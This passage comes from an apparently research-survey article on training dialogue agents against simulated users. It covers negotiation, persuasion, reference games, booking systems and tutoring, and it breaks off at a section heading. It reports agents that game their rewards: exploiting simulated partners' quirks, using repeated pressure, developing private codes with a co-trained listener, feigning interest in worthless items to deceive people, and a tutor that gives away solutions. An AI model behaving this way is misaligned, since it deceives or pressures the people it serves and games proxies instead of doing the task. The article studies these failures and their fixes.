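Training against the stubborn agent roughly halved the share of people who walked away. Because the starting model, reward and algorithm were the same, this is good evidence that the training partner caused the problem. People walked away most often from the agent trained against the fair partner, which fits this explanation. In separate tests between agents, Chawla and colleagues found that agents with little experience of failed deals tended to exploit fair ones.

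The new agent still bargained hard. In one game it turned down three offers before accepting all the hats and one ball, which gave it 9 points and the person 7. It had dropped its demand for the book, which was worth nothing to it and 4 points to the person.

By contrast, an agent trained against the fair partner asked for a book and a hat, worth 8 and 2 points to it. The person offered only the book. The agent could have accepted and scored 8 points, but it repeated its demand, and the person left, so it scored none. Two copies of the standard agent also failed to reach a deal in a sample conversation, where both kept insisting until they ran out of turns.

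Changing the reward also helped. The agents with the fair reward lost only 5% to 6% of people, whichever partner they had trained with. The simulated partner may still have accepted bad deals, but the fair reward gave the agents little incentive to seek them.

The agents' own scores ranged from 5.20 to 6.04 across all six versions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The standard agent's stubbornness therefore lowered people's scores without clearly raising the agent's own. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of Chawla and colleagues' games, the two sides entered different splits, mostly by mistake. The researchers corrected these entries by hand where they could. Lewis and colleagues counted every mismatch as a failed deal, so some of the failed deals in 2017 may have been mistakes rather than refusals.

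### Exploiting a partner by planning

Rollouts can exploit a simulated partner without any reward training or change to the agent's parameters. Before each turn, the agent in Lewis and colleagues' study drafts ten possible messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides itself, and calculates the points it would get. It then sends the message with the highest average, after giving less weight to outcomes on which the two sides might not agree.

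This works only as well as the agent's predictions of its partner. If the agent's model predicts that a partner will give in when a demand is repeated, repeating it gets a high average and the agent does so. The same happens with a counter-offer that begins with "I agree" if the model predicts the partner will then accept.

When the planning agent without reward training plays the imitation model, it predicts its partner's replies with the same network that produces them. Its predictions are therefore unusually good, except that it doesn't know the partner's item values. Its predictions of people are much less reliable. Planning with rollouts raised the imitation agent's score by 1.9 points against the model but only 0.5 against people.

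Some of the gain from rollouts carried over to people, probably because rollouts let the overly compliant imitation agent compare accepting an offer with asking for more. Adding reward training to rollouts raised the agent's score by another 1.0 point against the model but lowered it by 0.6 with people.

Freezing a policy's parameters is therefore not enough to prevent simulator exploitation, because a system that consults a simulated user while it plans can exploit that user's quirks in its first conversation.

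### Feigned interest

Another tactic in the 2017 study worked on people as well. Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as a concession.

In one example, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth points to the agent. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them, although it was worth 2 points. The agent then asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted, so the agent scored 10 and the person 6.

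This is a problem with the objective, which rewards a misleading demand as much as an honest one. It isn't simulator exploitation, because the tactic also earned points from a person. Lewis and colleagues say their agents learned to deceive without being designed to, and describe deceit as a skill that requires forming ideas about what the other side believes. The example is weak evidence of that skill, because an agent that opens by asking for nearly everything and then retreats would produce the same conversation. They also don't report how often the tactic succeeded.

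### Persuading a simulated listener

Repeated pressure could also earn reward for agents trained to persuade. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models to argue for a claim to a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, which played a sceptical listener. The listener rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, and the persuader earned reward when these ratings moved in its favour. Each side spoke three times, and the listener could not end the conversation early.

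Han and colleagues noticed that their persuader tended to repeat earlier turns instead of making new arguments. The prompt told it not to, and they added a penalty based on $\tau$, the share of eight-token sequences in a turn that also appeared in earlier turns:

$$r_{\text{repeat}} = \min(0,\; 0.1-\tau)$$

The repetition penalty is multiplied by 0.1 before being added to the main reward, which ranges from −1 to 1, so its effect is very small. A turn with 12% overlap loses 0.002, and a complete copy loses only 0.09. With ordinary reward training, repetition still rose to about 12% overlap late in training. It stayed low with the full method, which gives the persuader a list of likely objections and an estimate of how strongly the listener holds each one.

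Han and colleagues observed repetition, but they didn't test whether it earned the reward. In longer, ten-turn conversations, the ordinary reward-trained persuader stopped making progress after about three turns and sometimes lost some of its gains. By the end it was only about one point ahead of the untrained model on a 100-point scale, so it doesn't seem to have worn the listener down.

Repetition alone doesn't prove that an agent is exploiting its simulator, because language models also repeat themselves for other reasons. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) built an agent that asks people to donate to charity. They trained it without a simulated user because they thought a realistic one would be as hard to build as the persuader. Their starting model, trained only to predict human text, already repeated common sentences, often word for word. They tested each version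 on 50 real people. Filtering out repetitive and inconsistent replies raised the average donation only from \$0.33 to \$0.38. When they also trained a model to choose replies as a human expert would, the average reached \$0.62.

The evidence is clearer that one of Han and colleagues' persuaders depended on its training listener. With that listener, Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reward training increased the average shift in agreement from 8.4 to 14.7 points. With two listeners not used in training, the shift rose from 5.4 to 12.9 for Llama 3.1 but fell from 21.5 to 16.2 for Phi-4. A second persuader, built on a different base model, improved with all three listeners, so this kind of training doesn't always produce such a loss.

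No one tested these persuaders on people. Human experts only read 100 of the conversations and judged what the simulated listener believed afterward. Their judgments matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time, which shows that the ratings fit the text but not that a person would have changed their mind.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built a simulated listener that can end the conversation. Its instructions describe a particular kind of resistance, such as a dislike of being pressured. At each turn, it first checks whether the persuader's last two or more turns contained only repetition, reworded arguments, emotional pressure or evasion. If so, it should leave without making a decision, and the persuader loses 1 point. The persuader gains 3 points for full acceptance and loses 3 for a final rejection. The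 persuader's prompt also forbids repeating a point.

These rules guard against repeated pressure, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much pressure the trained persuader applied or compare this listener with one that lacked the rules. The protection also depends on the language model following its instructions, since no separate program tracks the listener's trust or resistance.

The results give some indirect reassurance. Training raised the rate of full acceptance from 5.0% to 52.5% and shortened conversations from 8.1 turns to 5.7. The trained persuader usually began by asking about the listener's concerns and then offered concrete plans. When Liu and colleagues tried three models as the listener on a smaller set of scenarios, full acceptance ranged from 45% to 75%. They did not test the persuader with people.

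Part of the reward came from three yes-or-no questions the listener answered after each turn: whether the persuader understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener now felt more open to the proposal. The reward increased when the answers became more favourable. With double the usual weight on these answers, acceptance rose during later training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% in new scenarios. Asking about the listener's concerns improved the answers most but was not significantly linked to acceptance.

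None of the three questions asks whether the listener feels pressured. Liu and colleagues describe how to add one that would lower the persuader's reward as pressure rises, but they did not use it in their experiments.

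## Speakers that learn messages only their trained listener understands

In a negotiation, an odd message may show either language drift or a change of strategy. Drift is easier to measure in reference games. The speaker, which is the policy, sees several images and sends a message about one of them, the target. The listener, which is the user simulator, sees the same images and guesses which one is the target. Both earn a reward if the guess is correct. Researchers can then give the same messages to people and compare their success rate with the listener's.

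### How a pair settles on a private code

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse the smallest version of such a game, with two things to describe, two messages and two possible responses. Suppose the objects are a circle and a square. Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker uses the right word, and $l$ the probability that the listener picks the object the word names. The pair succeeds with probability

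$$S = s\,l + (1-s)(1-l)$$

The second term covers errors that cancel out, as when the speaker calls the circle "square" and the listener takes "square" to mean the circle. Training moves each agent in the direction that raises $S$. The slope of $S$ is $2l-1$ for the speaker and $2s-1$ for the listener, so each moves towards English only if the other is right more than half the time.

Suppose training starts at $s=0.3$ and $l=0.6$, and each step changes a value by a tenth of its slope. The speaker mislabels most objects, so the listener gains by reversing the words, and $l$ falls to 0.56. The listener still takes the words at their English meaning more often than not, so the speaker gains by labelling correctly, and $s$ rises to 0.32. After three steps $s$ is 0.34 and $l$ is 0.49. Now the listener reverses the words more often than not, so the speaker gains by mislabelling too, and both values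 fall to zero. The pair then succeeds every time, but a person who knows English would always pick the wrong object.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with the swapped code whenever $s+l$ starts below 1. Fixing the listener prevents this but limits the score. If $l$ stayed at 0.6, the speaker's slope would always be positive and $s$ would rise to 1. The speaker would then succeed every time with a person who knows the words, but only 60% of the time with the listener.

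The speaker in this example starts out worse than chance. That is unlikely for common words, but agents with larger vocabularies may have learned some words poorly. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) tracked a speaker with a 25-word vocabulary. At first, the speaker's most likely word for one property of an object was the right one, but joint training gradually replaced it with another.

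Jacob and colleagues address this problem by training one listener with two speakers on two tasks that call for opposite responses to the same object. If the speakers start out identical, their initial errors push the listener in opposite directions and cancel. The outcome then depends on what the listener knew at the start, so a listener that is initially right more than half the time keeps the English meanings.

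They also tested this remedy in a strategy game, where an instructor picks from 500 human-written orders and an executor moves the army. When the two were trained together with winning as the only goal, executors sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordmen, because spearmen are slightly stronger. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over the types of unit ordered, was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three.

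The first executor won 65.7% of its games with its own instructor and 48.4% with a new instructor trained only to imitate people. The second won 76.5% with its own instructor and 60.7% with the new one. Both win rates fell by about 16 or 17 points, so the second executor did better with the new instructor mainly because it was the stronger player.

### Three types of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divide language drift into three types and propose a measure for each. In their experiments, a speaker described a cartoon scene of two children, and a listener chose between that scene and a similar one.

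Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One speaker described a scene with a tent as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. The measure is the log probability of the message under a language model that can't see the image. It averaged −8.6 for a speaker trained only on human captions, and −442 for one that was then also trained for reward without any restraint.

Semantic drift occurs when a message no longer matches the target under the ordinary meanings of its words. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground and produced "the tent is in the tree". Lazaridou and colleagues measure drift with the log probability of the message under a model that sees the target. They also count how many of the message's words appear in human captions of the same image. The log probability changes little when a speaker only occasionally swaps words. The speaker that misused "tree" averaged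 −8.8, compared with −7.7 for the caption-trained speaker. Log probability also didn't significantly predict whether people would pick the right image, while word overlap did for most speakers.

Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the jointly trained listener interprets the speaker's message and how a person does. It is measured as the success rate with that listener minus the success rate with people, which is the transfer gap in accuracy.

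This third type can occur even when every message is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues built a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target. When training changed only how it chose, it succeeded 88% of the time with its listener and 92% with people. When training also changed how both agents processed images, it succeeded 96% of the time with its listener and 88% with people. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", and its listener picked the correct scene even though the sentence was true of both. The pair had apparently attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image. Measures of fluency or truth can't detect such a code, because the messages themselves are both.

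### Joint and fixed listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues trained several speakers jointly with a listener. They then tested each speaker with that listener, with people, and with a separate fixed listener that had learned from human captions chosen to distinguish the images. Guessing at random gives 50% accuracy.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | not tested | 50% |
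| Captions only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the caption model | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Reward and captions together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranker that scores whole captions | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Reranker that predicts the listener's choice | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker with the best training score was useless to people. Reward training also made the second speaker worse with people wherever it could change how the speaker wrote. The rerankers avoided this because a fixed caption model proposed 20 captions, and reward training affected only which one the speaker sent. Only the last speaker in the table did significantly better with people than the speaker trained on captions alone.

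The fixed listener's results were close to people's for most speakers, so Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers with that listener. Success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the penalty and from 81% to 86% for the first reranker, but barely changed for the second reranker, at 87%. The speaker trained on both reward and captions reached 80% with the fixed listener but only 68% with people, down slightly from 71% before retraining.

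### Fluency and grounding in the translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a translation game that shows which words change meaning, whereas a reference game records only whether the listener picked correctly. One agent translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the log probability that the second gives to the correct German caption, and both learn together. Both start with ordinary translation training, so the first agent's messages start out as English. Every caption also has a human English version, which researchers can compare directly with the agent's message.

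Lee and colleagues added two more rewards. The fluency reward is the log probability of the message under an English language model. The grounding reward uses a separate model that matches captions to photographs, and it rises when the message helps that model identify the photograph the caption describes. The table gives BLEU scores against human translations for versions whose fluency model was trained on Wikipedia.

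| Training of the first agent | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept fixed while the second agent learned | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task and grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task, fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With only the task reward, the agent turned "an old man" into "a old teaching" and ended the sentence by repeating "table". Its partner still produced the correct German word for "man". In another run, the agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

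The fluency reward restored much of the grammar. The agent produced 72% of the determiners, such as "the", that humans used, up from 57%. The share barely changed for nouns and verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. In one caption, the man's black jacket became "a jacket". The agent also started adding quotation marks, which are common in text used to train language models but rare in captions. A fluency score rewards any likely sentence, even if it leaves out information the partner or a person needs.

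Adding the grounding reward brought adjectives back to 33% and raised verbs from 18% to 26%. Lee and colleagues found no word swaps like "punk" in this version. The choice of fluency model mattered at least as much. One trained on image captions raised the English score to 25.1 without grounding and 26.2 with it. These results show that the English stayed closer to human translations, but no people judged the messages, so they don't show how well readers understood it.

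### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues' method needs no photographs and no separate fluency model. It relies on repeated copying, an idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. They start with a speaker and listener trained on human language, called the students, and repeat four steps:

1. Copy both students to make a teacher pair.
2. Train the teachers together for task reward. In the translation game this took 4,000 updates.
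3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for the training examples, and train the student speaker to imitate them for only 200 updates.
4. Keep the new student speaker fixed and train the student listener to work with it, for 300 updates.

The short imitation phase is meant to pass on regular patterns, which a student learns quickly, and to lose irregular ones. In most rounds, a language model did assign higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's. If the second step is too short, the agents learn little about the task, and if it is too long, the teacher has already drifted.

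In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.1 but cut the English score from 29.4 to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning reached 28.3 in German and kept the English score at 29.4. Its closest competitor combined task training with supervised training on human translations, much like the supervised updates of 2017, and scored 27.4 in German and 29.7 in English. Giving the human data five times as much weight raised the English score to 30.8 but lowered the German score to 24.6. Seeded iterated learning therefore beat its closest competitor by about one point in German, without returning to the human data.

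The procedure limits drift only while it runs. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. Rare words were also a problem throughout, and one message read "a man that the datawall of the datad."

In a small test with 22 people, readers who could see the French original preferred the method's English to that of ordinary joint training in 88% of comparisons, and to that of the version with supervised training in 63%. The 63% result was not high enough to rule out chance.

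### Why a fixed listener can be exploited

A fixed listener can't agree on a new code with the speaker, but it may already respond to nonsense in ways the speaker can use. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, demonstrate this with a game in which the speaker must distinguish one coloured shape from two others. They first trained listeners on correct descriptions such as "blue circle". They then kept one listener fixed and trained a speaker to minimise

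$$-\log L(t \mid u)$$

where $L(t\mid u)$ is the probability that the listener gives to the target $t$ after message $u$.

A speaker limited to the 15 words and symbols used in the shape descriptions succeeded 90% of the time on new games with its training listener and 80% with held-out listeners. Another speaker could use the roughly 51,000 word pieces in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It succeeded 94% of the time with its training listener but 36% with held-out listeners, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the pieces it used came from the shape descriptions. Testing only on new images would not have revealed the failure, because the speaker still did well on them with its training listener.

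This happened because the listener was confident about messages unlike any in its training data. It had learned what "blue" and "circle" mean but had no examples of most other word pieces, so its parameters for them presumably stayed near their random starting values. It still had to divide its probability among the three images, and it was never trained to divide it evenly when a message was meaningless. Wang and colleagues confirmed that it was nearly as certain about nonsense as about correct descriptions.

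Reward training then searches for whichever nonsense the listener happens to associate with the target. A message can contain up to ten pieces, which gives about $10^{47}$ possible messages of full length with the large vocabulary, compared with about $10^{12}$ with the small one. Other listeners have different accidental associations, so the messages fail with them. (Overconfidence is only one source of quirks in simulated users.)

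Wang and colleagues' correction is to average several listeners, each trained on different data from a different random start:

$$\bar{L}(t\mid u) = \frac{L_1(t\mid u) + L_2(t\mid u) + \dots + L_n(t\mid u)}{n}$$

If a nonsense message leads one listener to give the target a probability of 0.98, the speaker's loss is only 0.02. If 30 listeners disagree about the message and give the target an average probability of about one third, the loss is 1.1, so training moves the speaker away from that message. "Blue circle" still has a low loss because every listener learned the same meaning for it.

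As the number of listeners rose from 1 to 30, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed, and the share of word pieces that came from the shape descriptions rose from 1% to 48%. More than half still came from elsewhere, and the speaker often repeated words, so agreement among listeners did not guarantee good English. The held-out listeners had the same design as the training listeners and learned from the same kind of data, so people might not have understood the messages as well as these listeners did.

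Dropout takes less compute than training several listeners, but it did not help. It imitates a group by randomly switching off different parts of a single listener. The resulting variants were still confident about nonsense, probably because they shared most of their parameters and so made the same mistakes.

### Tests with larger models

The networks in these experiments, from 2019 to 2021, were small and had learned far less language than current models. Words can still drift in meaning in larger models. Sullivan and Koller found that a Llama model, small by current standards and trained only to answer school mathematics problems correctly, began to use terms in its reasoning with different meanings. In communication games, recent work usually avoids training both the speaker and the listener. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes a speaker that learns from an already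 fluent listener, and warns that training them together would probably shift the meanings of words.

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a speaker based on Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The speaker described objects in photographs to a fixed copy of Molmo, with a penalty for moving too far from its original language. When it earned reward for correct identification, its success with people rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, so the skill it learned transferred to human listeners. Its descriptions also grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words, while people needed only 3.4 words to reach 92.5%.

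Other rewards gave credit for individual words, based on where the listener pointed after each one. They produced much shorter messages and some signs of exploitation. A speaker rewarded for words that moved the listener's guess closer to the target used 4.4 words. It did well with a held-out machine listener, but people succeeded only 73.9% of the time, slightly less than before training. A speaker rewarded only for words up to the listener's first correct guess used 2.0 words, and people's success fell to 66.8%.

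Wright and Suhr also trained a listener to predict where people look as they hear a description. With this listener, the first of these rewards gave 75.5% success using 4.0 words, and another reward gave 80.0% using 9.5 words. A more human-like listener seems to help, although the improvement with the first reward is small.

Short messages can also be useful when the speaker and a person develop them together. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, to describe the same four images repeatedly. For each turn, they sampled four descriptions, tested them on a fixed listener, and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that worked. With photographs, the speaker's messages to people became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. Rewarding success alone made messages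 7% longer, and rewarding brevity alone left a GPT-5-mini listener with near-chance accuracy.

The speaker forms these shortened messages during the conversation, unlike the private codes of jointly trained pairs. A person sees the longer description first and can follow as it gets shorter. The speaker also produced the training data before learning anything from the game, so it had little chance to find its listener's quirks over many rounds.

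## Booking systems that succeed with only the simulator they were trained on

Most booking systems choose from a short list of moves and leave the wording to templates, so they seldom develop a private language. They can still learn a routine that works with one simulated customer and few others. Researchers usually check for this with a cross-simulator test, in which they train a policy on one simulator and score it on others.

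### How a fixed agenda rewards a routine

In the restaurant task of Shi and colleagues, the agenda-based simulated customer follows hand-written rules and always opens by naming a type of restaurant. After a recommendation, it either moves on to the next item or asks for another option. A policy can therefore learn to complete the agenda in the fewest turns. Every turn incurs a penalty, so an extra check lowers the reward unless the simulated customer sometimes needs it. Training does not cover requests that the rules never produce.

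*High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Tang, Kulkarni and Yang, 2021) gives an example of a hotel-booking policy trained this way. The policy correctly gave the hotel's postcode, address and phone number, but when the customer asked which area of the city the hotel was in, it replied that there were many attractions in the centre. The customer left without booking. This is a failure on an unfamiliar question, since the policy gained nothing from its irrelevant answer.

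Tang and colleagues tried to broaden the training with neural networks that imitated the rule-based customer, each trained from a different random start. Their best version used five networks for stretches of up to five turns, adding one exchange with a network for every five with the original simulator. This raised the success rate of their strongest policy from 86.5% to 93.2%. Without these limits, the success rate fell to 72.8% because the networks' errors accumulated over the conversation. But Tang and colleagues tested every version on the original rule-based simulator, so the improvement doesn't show that the policies would cope better with people.

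### The first cross-simulator test

In 2005, researchers usually scored a learned policy on the simulator that had trained it. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, objected that this amounts to testing on the training data. They built three simulators from 697 recorded conversations between people and four travel-booking systems:

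- The Bigram model chooses a reply based only on the policy's last move, according to how often people had replied that way.
- The Levin model allows only selected pairings of system move and reply, which makes its conversations more orderly.
- The Pietquin model adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

The policy had to obtain and confirm the origin, destination, date and time of a flight. During training, it earned 20 points for finishing and lost 1 point per move. For the final comparison, Schatzmann and colleagues gave 25 points for each item obtained and another 25 for each item confirmed, and again subtracted 1 point per move.

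The policy trained on the Bigram model averaged 129.9 points with that model but only 62.9 with the Pietquin model. For comparison, the best of the four hand-designed systems had averaged 108.2 with real callers. Policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models still did well with the Bigram model, where all three policies scored about the same. Testing only with the Bigram model, the weakest simulator, would not have revealed the difference between them.

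Schatzmann and colleagues traced the drop to how the Bigram-trained policy confirmed information. A booking system can confirm a destination explicitly, by asking whether the caller said London, or implicitly, by mentioning London and carrying on. In many situations, the policy made an implicit confirmation and asked nothing else. The Bigram model replied anyway, because it was trained on turns where people did respond and didn't account for how often an implicit confirmation alone gets no answer. The Pietquin model was much less likely to reply, so the policy could spend several turns trying to confirm the same items and lose a point each time.

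All three policies also opened by asking for all four items at once. On average, they requested more than 90% of the missing items at each point, compared with between 24% and 43% for the hand-designed systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that so many questions would cause recognition errors and misunderstandings with real callers, and make some hang up. None of the three simulators modelled these effects, so the policies could benefit from unrealistic cooperation with any of them, and the cross-simulator test could not reveal the problem. The researchers noticed this behaviour by inspecting the policies' moves, but did not test it with people.

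They also looked for evidence in the recorded conversations. If a learned policy is good, conversations should score higher when the old systems happened to act more like it. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one and 0.16 for the Bigram-trained one. All three correlations are weak, and the last was not statistically significant, but they rank the policies in the same order as the sophistication of their simulators.

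### A neural customer and an agenda-based one

In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained a neural simulator on 1,609 conversations between real users and a restaurant-recommendation system. It writes sentences, whereas the agenda-based simulator they compared it with produces structured moves, such as a request for Spanish food. A customer could specify the food, area and price range, and wanted details such as a phone number. If no restaurant matched, the customer changed the goal. The researchers tested policies trained on each simulator with the other simulator, and then with people.

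A successful conversation earned 20 points, minus 1 per turn, with a limit of 25 turns. Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies on each simulator from different random starts and scored each policy over 1,000 conversations with each simulator. The table gives average success rates after a short and a long period of training.

| Training simulator | Training conversations | Success with neural simulator | Success with agenda-based simulator |
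|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,000 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based | 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Agenda-based | 4,000 | 45.5% | 99.5% |

After the longer training, the agenda-trained policies almost never failed with their own simulator but failed more than half the time with the neural one. The neural-trained policies did well with both. Part of this difference may come from the pattern-matching program that interpreted the neural simulator's sentences, because the agenda-trained policies had not encountered its mistakes in training.

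When the policies trained with the neural simulator were trained for longer, their success with that simulator rose by 1.2 points, but their success with the agenda-based one fell by 3.3. Kreyssig and colleagues saw this decline in all five policies and suggest that the policies may have learned to exploit shortcomings in the neural simulator. The result shows overfitting, but they do not identify a shortcoming or describe any behaviour that exploited one.

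Mechanical Turk workers tested two policies from each training simulator: the one that had done best with the neural simulator and the one that had done best with the agenda-based simulator. They held 250 spoken conversations with each policy and reported whether they had succeeded. In both pairs, the policy that had done best with the simulator it was not trained on succeeded more often with people: 93.4% against 91.8% for the neural-trained policies, and 90.0% against 88.5% for the agenda-trained ones. The policy that reached 93.4% had trained for only 1,000 conversations.

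These differences are much smaller than those in the grid. The agenda-trained policy succeeded with 90.0% of people, but only 71.5% of the time with the neural simulator. People reported success themselves, whereas the simulator's conversations were scored automatically, and all of the people's goals were achievable, which made the task easier. With 250 conversations per policy, chance could also plausibly explain even the largest difference, 4.9 points.

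### How to read the grid

If a table lists the training simulators in rows and the test simulators in columns, in the same order, its diagonal shows how each policy does with the simulator it was trained on. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere suggest that policies have specialised, but a low score can also mean that the test simulator is difficult for any policy.

*GenTUS* (2022) tests policies with a neural simulator, also called GenTUS, and an agenda-based one that speaks in templates. The agenda-trained policy succeeded 78% of the time with its own simulator but only 50% with GenTUS. Most of that 28-point drop reflects the difficulty of GenTUS rather than overfitting, since even the policy trained on GenTUS reached only 53% with it. In Kreyssig and colleagues' grid, by contrast, the neural-trained policies succeeded 96.6% of the time with the simulator on which the agenda-trained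 ones did poorly.

A short calculation can separate the two explanations. Let $G_{ij}$ be the success rate of a policy trained on simulator $i$ and tested on simulator $j$. The specialisation between two simulators is

$$G_{ii}+G_{jj}-G_{ij}-G_{ji}$$

The result is 13 points for the GenTUS example and 56.6 for Kreyssig and colleagues' longer-trained policies. It would be zero if each score were just the sum of how good the policy was and how easy the simulator was.

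The total doesn't show which policy transfers badly, so the two off-diagonal scores also need comparing. *ConvLab-3* (2022) provides a clear case with a third simulator, TUS:

| Training simulator | Tested on agenda-based | Tested on TUS | Tested on GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 93% | 71% | 56% |
| TUS | 87% | 79% | 59% |
| GenTUS | 89% | 86% | 63% |

The GenTUS-trained policy did worst with its own simulator (bottom row), which suggests that the simulators differ in difficulty. Comparing policies within a column holds the difficulty constant. The GenTUS-trained policy scored 4 points below the agenda-trained one on the agenda simulator and 7 points above it on GenTUS. The middle column gives the fairest comparison between those two, because neither had trained on TUS. There, the GenTUS-trained policy scored 15 points higher than the agenda-trained one and even beat the policy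 trained on TUS.

Testing the policy before reward training also helps. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (2022) starts from a policy trained to imitate human conversations, which succeeded 79.1% of the time with an agenda-based simulator and 73.6% with a neural one. Reward training on the agenda-based simulator left these rates almost unchanged, at 79.3% and 73.5% on average. Without the starting scores, the 73.5% might look like damage from the training. Reward training on the neural simulator raised the rates to 80.1% with the agenda-based simulator and 80.2% with the neural one.

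Some policies transfer well to other simulators. In *User Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* (2018), the reward-trained policy completed tasks equally well with every simulator. Two later papers test transfer with customers simulated by language models. *DuetSim* (2024) reports better transfer from a language-model simulator to an agenda-based one than in the other direction. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports gains with every unseen simulator, although the simulators differed greatly in strictness.

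### Six simulators and human ratings

Shi and colleagues' grid is larger and allows a comparison with people for every policy. Three of their simulators used agenda rules to decide what the customer would do next, and three learned this from human conversations. In each group, one simulator filled in templates, another retrieved sentences from human conversations, and the third generated its wording with a neural network. The learned simulator that generated its wording used a single network to decide both what to do and how to say it.

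One policy was trained on each simulator, then tested in 200 conversations with every simulator. In the table, A stands for agenda rules and L for learned behaviour. The last column shows the share of problems solved for about 100 Mechanical Turk workers per policy, with partial solutions counted as half. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | A, template | A, retrieved | A, generated | L, template | L, retrieved | L, generated | People |
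|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, template | 97.5 | 54.0 | 72.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| A, retrieved | 96.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| A, generated | 79.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| L, template | 30.5 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| L, retrieved | 30.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 82.3 |
| L, generated | 20.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 60.7 |

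The agenda-trained policies did well with the learned simulators, but the policies trained on learned simulators succeeded at most 35.5% of the time with the agenda-based ones. This is the opposite of Kreyssig and colleagues' result, so training on a learned simulator isn't always better. Shi and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the lack of practice mentioned earlier, since only the agenda rules explicitly included a request for anything else. They do not identify a quirk that the policies exploited.

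The customer's wording also affected success. The first two simulators in the table follow the same agenda rules, but the policy trained on templates succeeded only 54% of the time when the customer used retrieved human sentences. The policy trained on retrieved sentences succeeded 96% of the time with templates. The policy's input included a count of the words in the customer's latest message, so the policy trained on templates may have learned to rely on their wording. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

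The policy trained on agenda rules and retrieved sentences had the second-lowest score with its own simulator and the highest with people. Ranking the six policies by average success with the other five simulators gives nearly the same order as ranking them by success with people (a rank correlation of 0.83), while success with their own simulators gives an almost unrelated order (−0.09). The order of the middle policies is uncertain because the sample is small and the human scores have margins of error of 5 to 7 points.

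The grid was much worse at predicting how often people would succeed. The policy trained on learned behaviour and templates solved 78.1% of people's problems, although its success rate with the agenda-based simulators was only between 23% and 35.5%. Those simulators exposed a real weakness, but most people who used the policy evidently did not run into it.

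## Tutors that give simulated students the answer

Unlike a booking system, which has done its job once the customer has a table, a tutor succeeds only if the student can later solve problems alone. That is hard to measure during training, so developers reward a proxy, such as whether the simulated student gets the right answer after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a maths tutor this way in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. Without a further penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations.

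### The experiment

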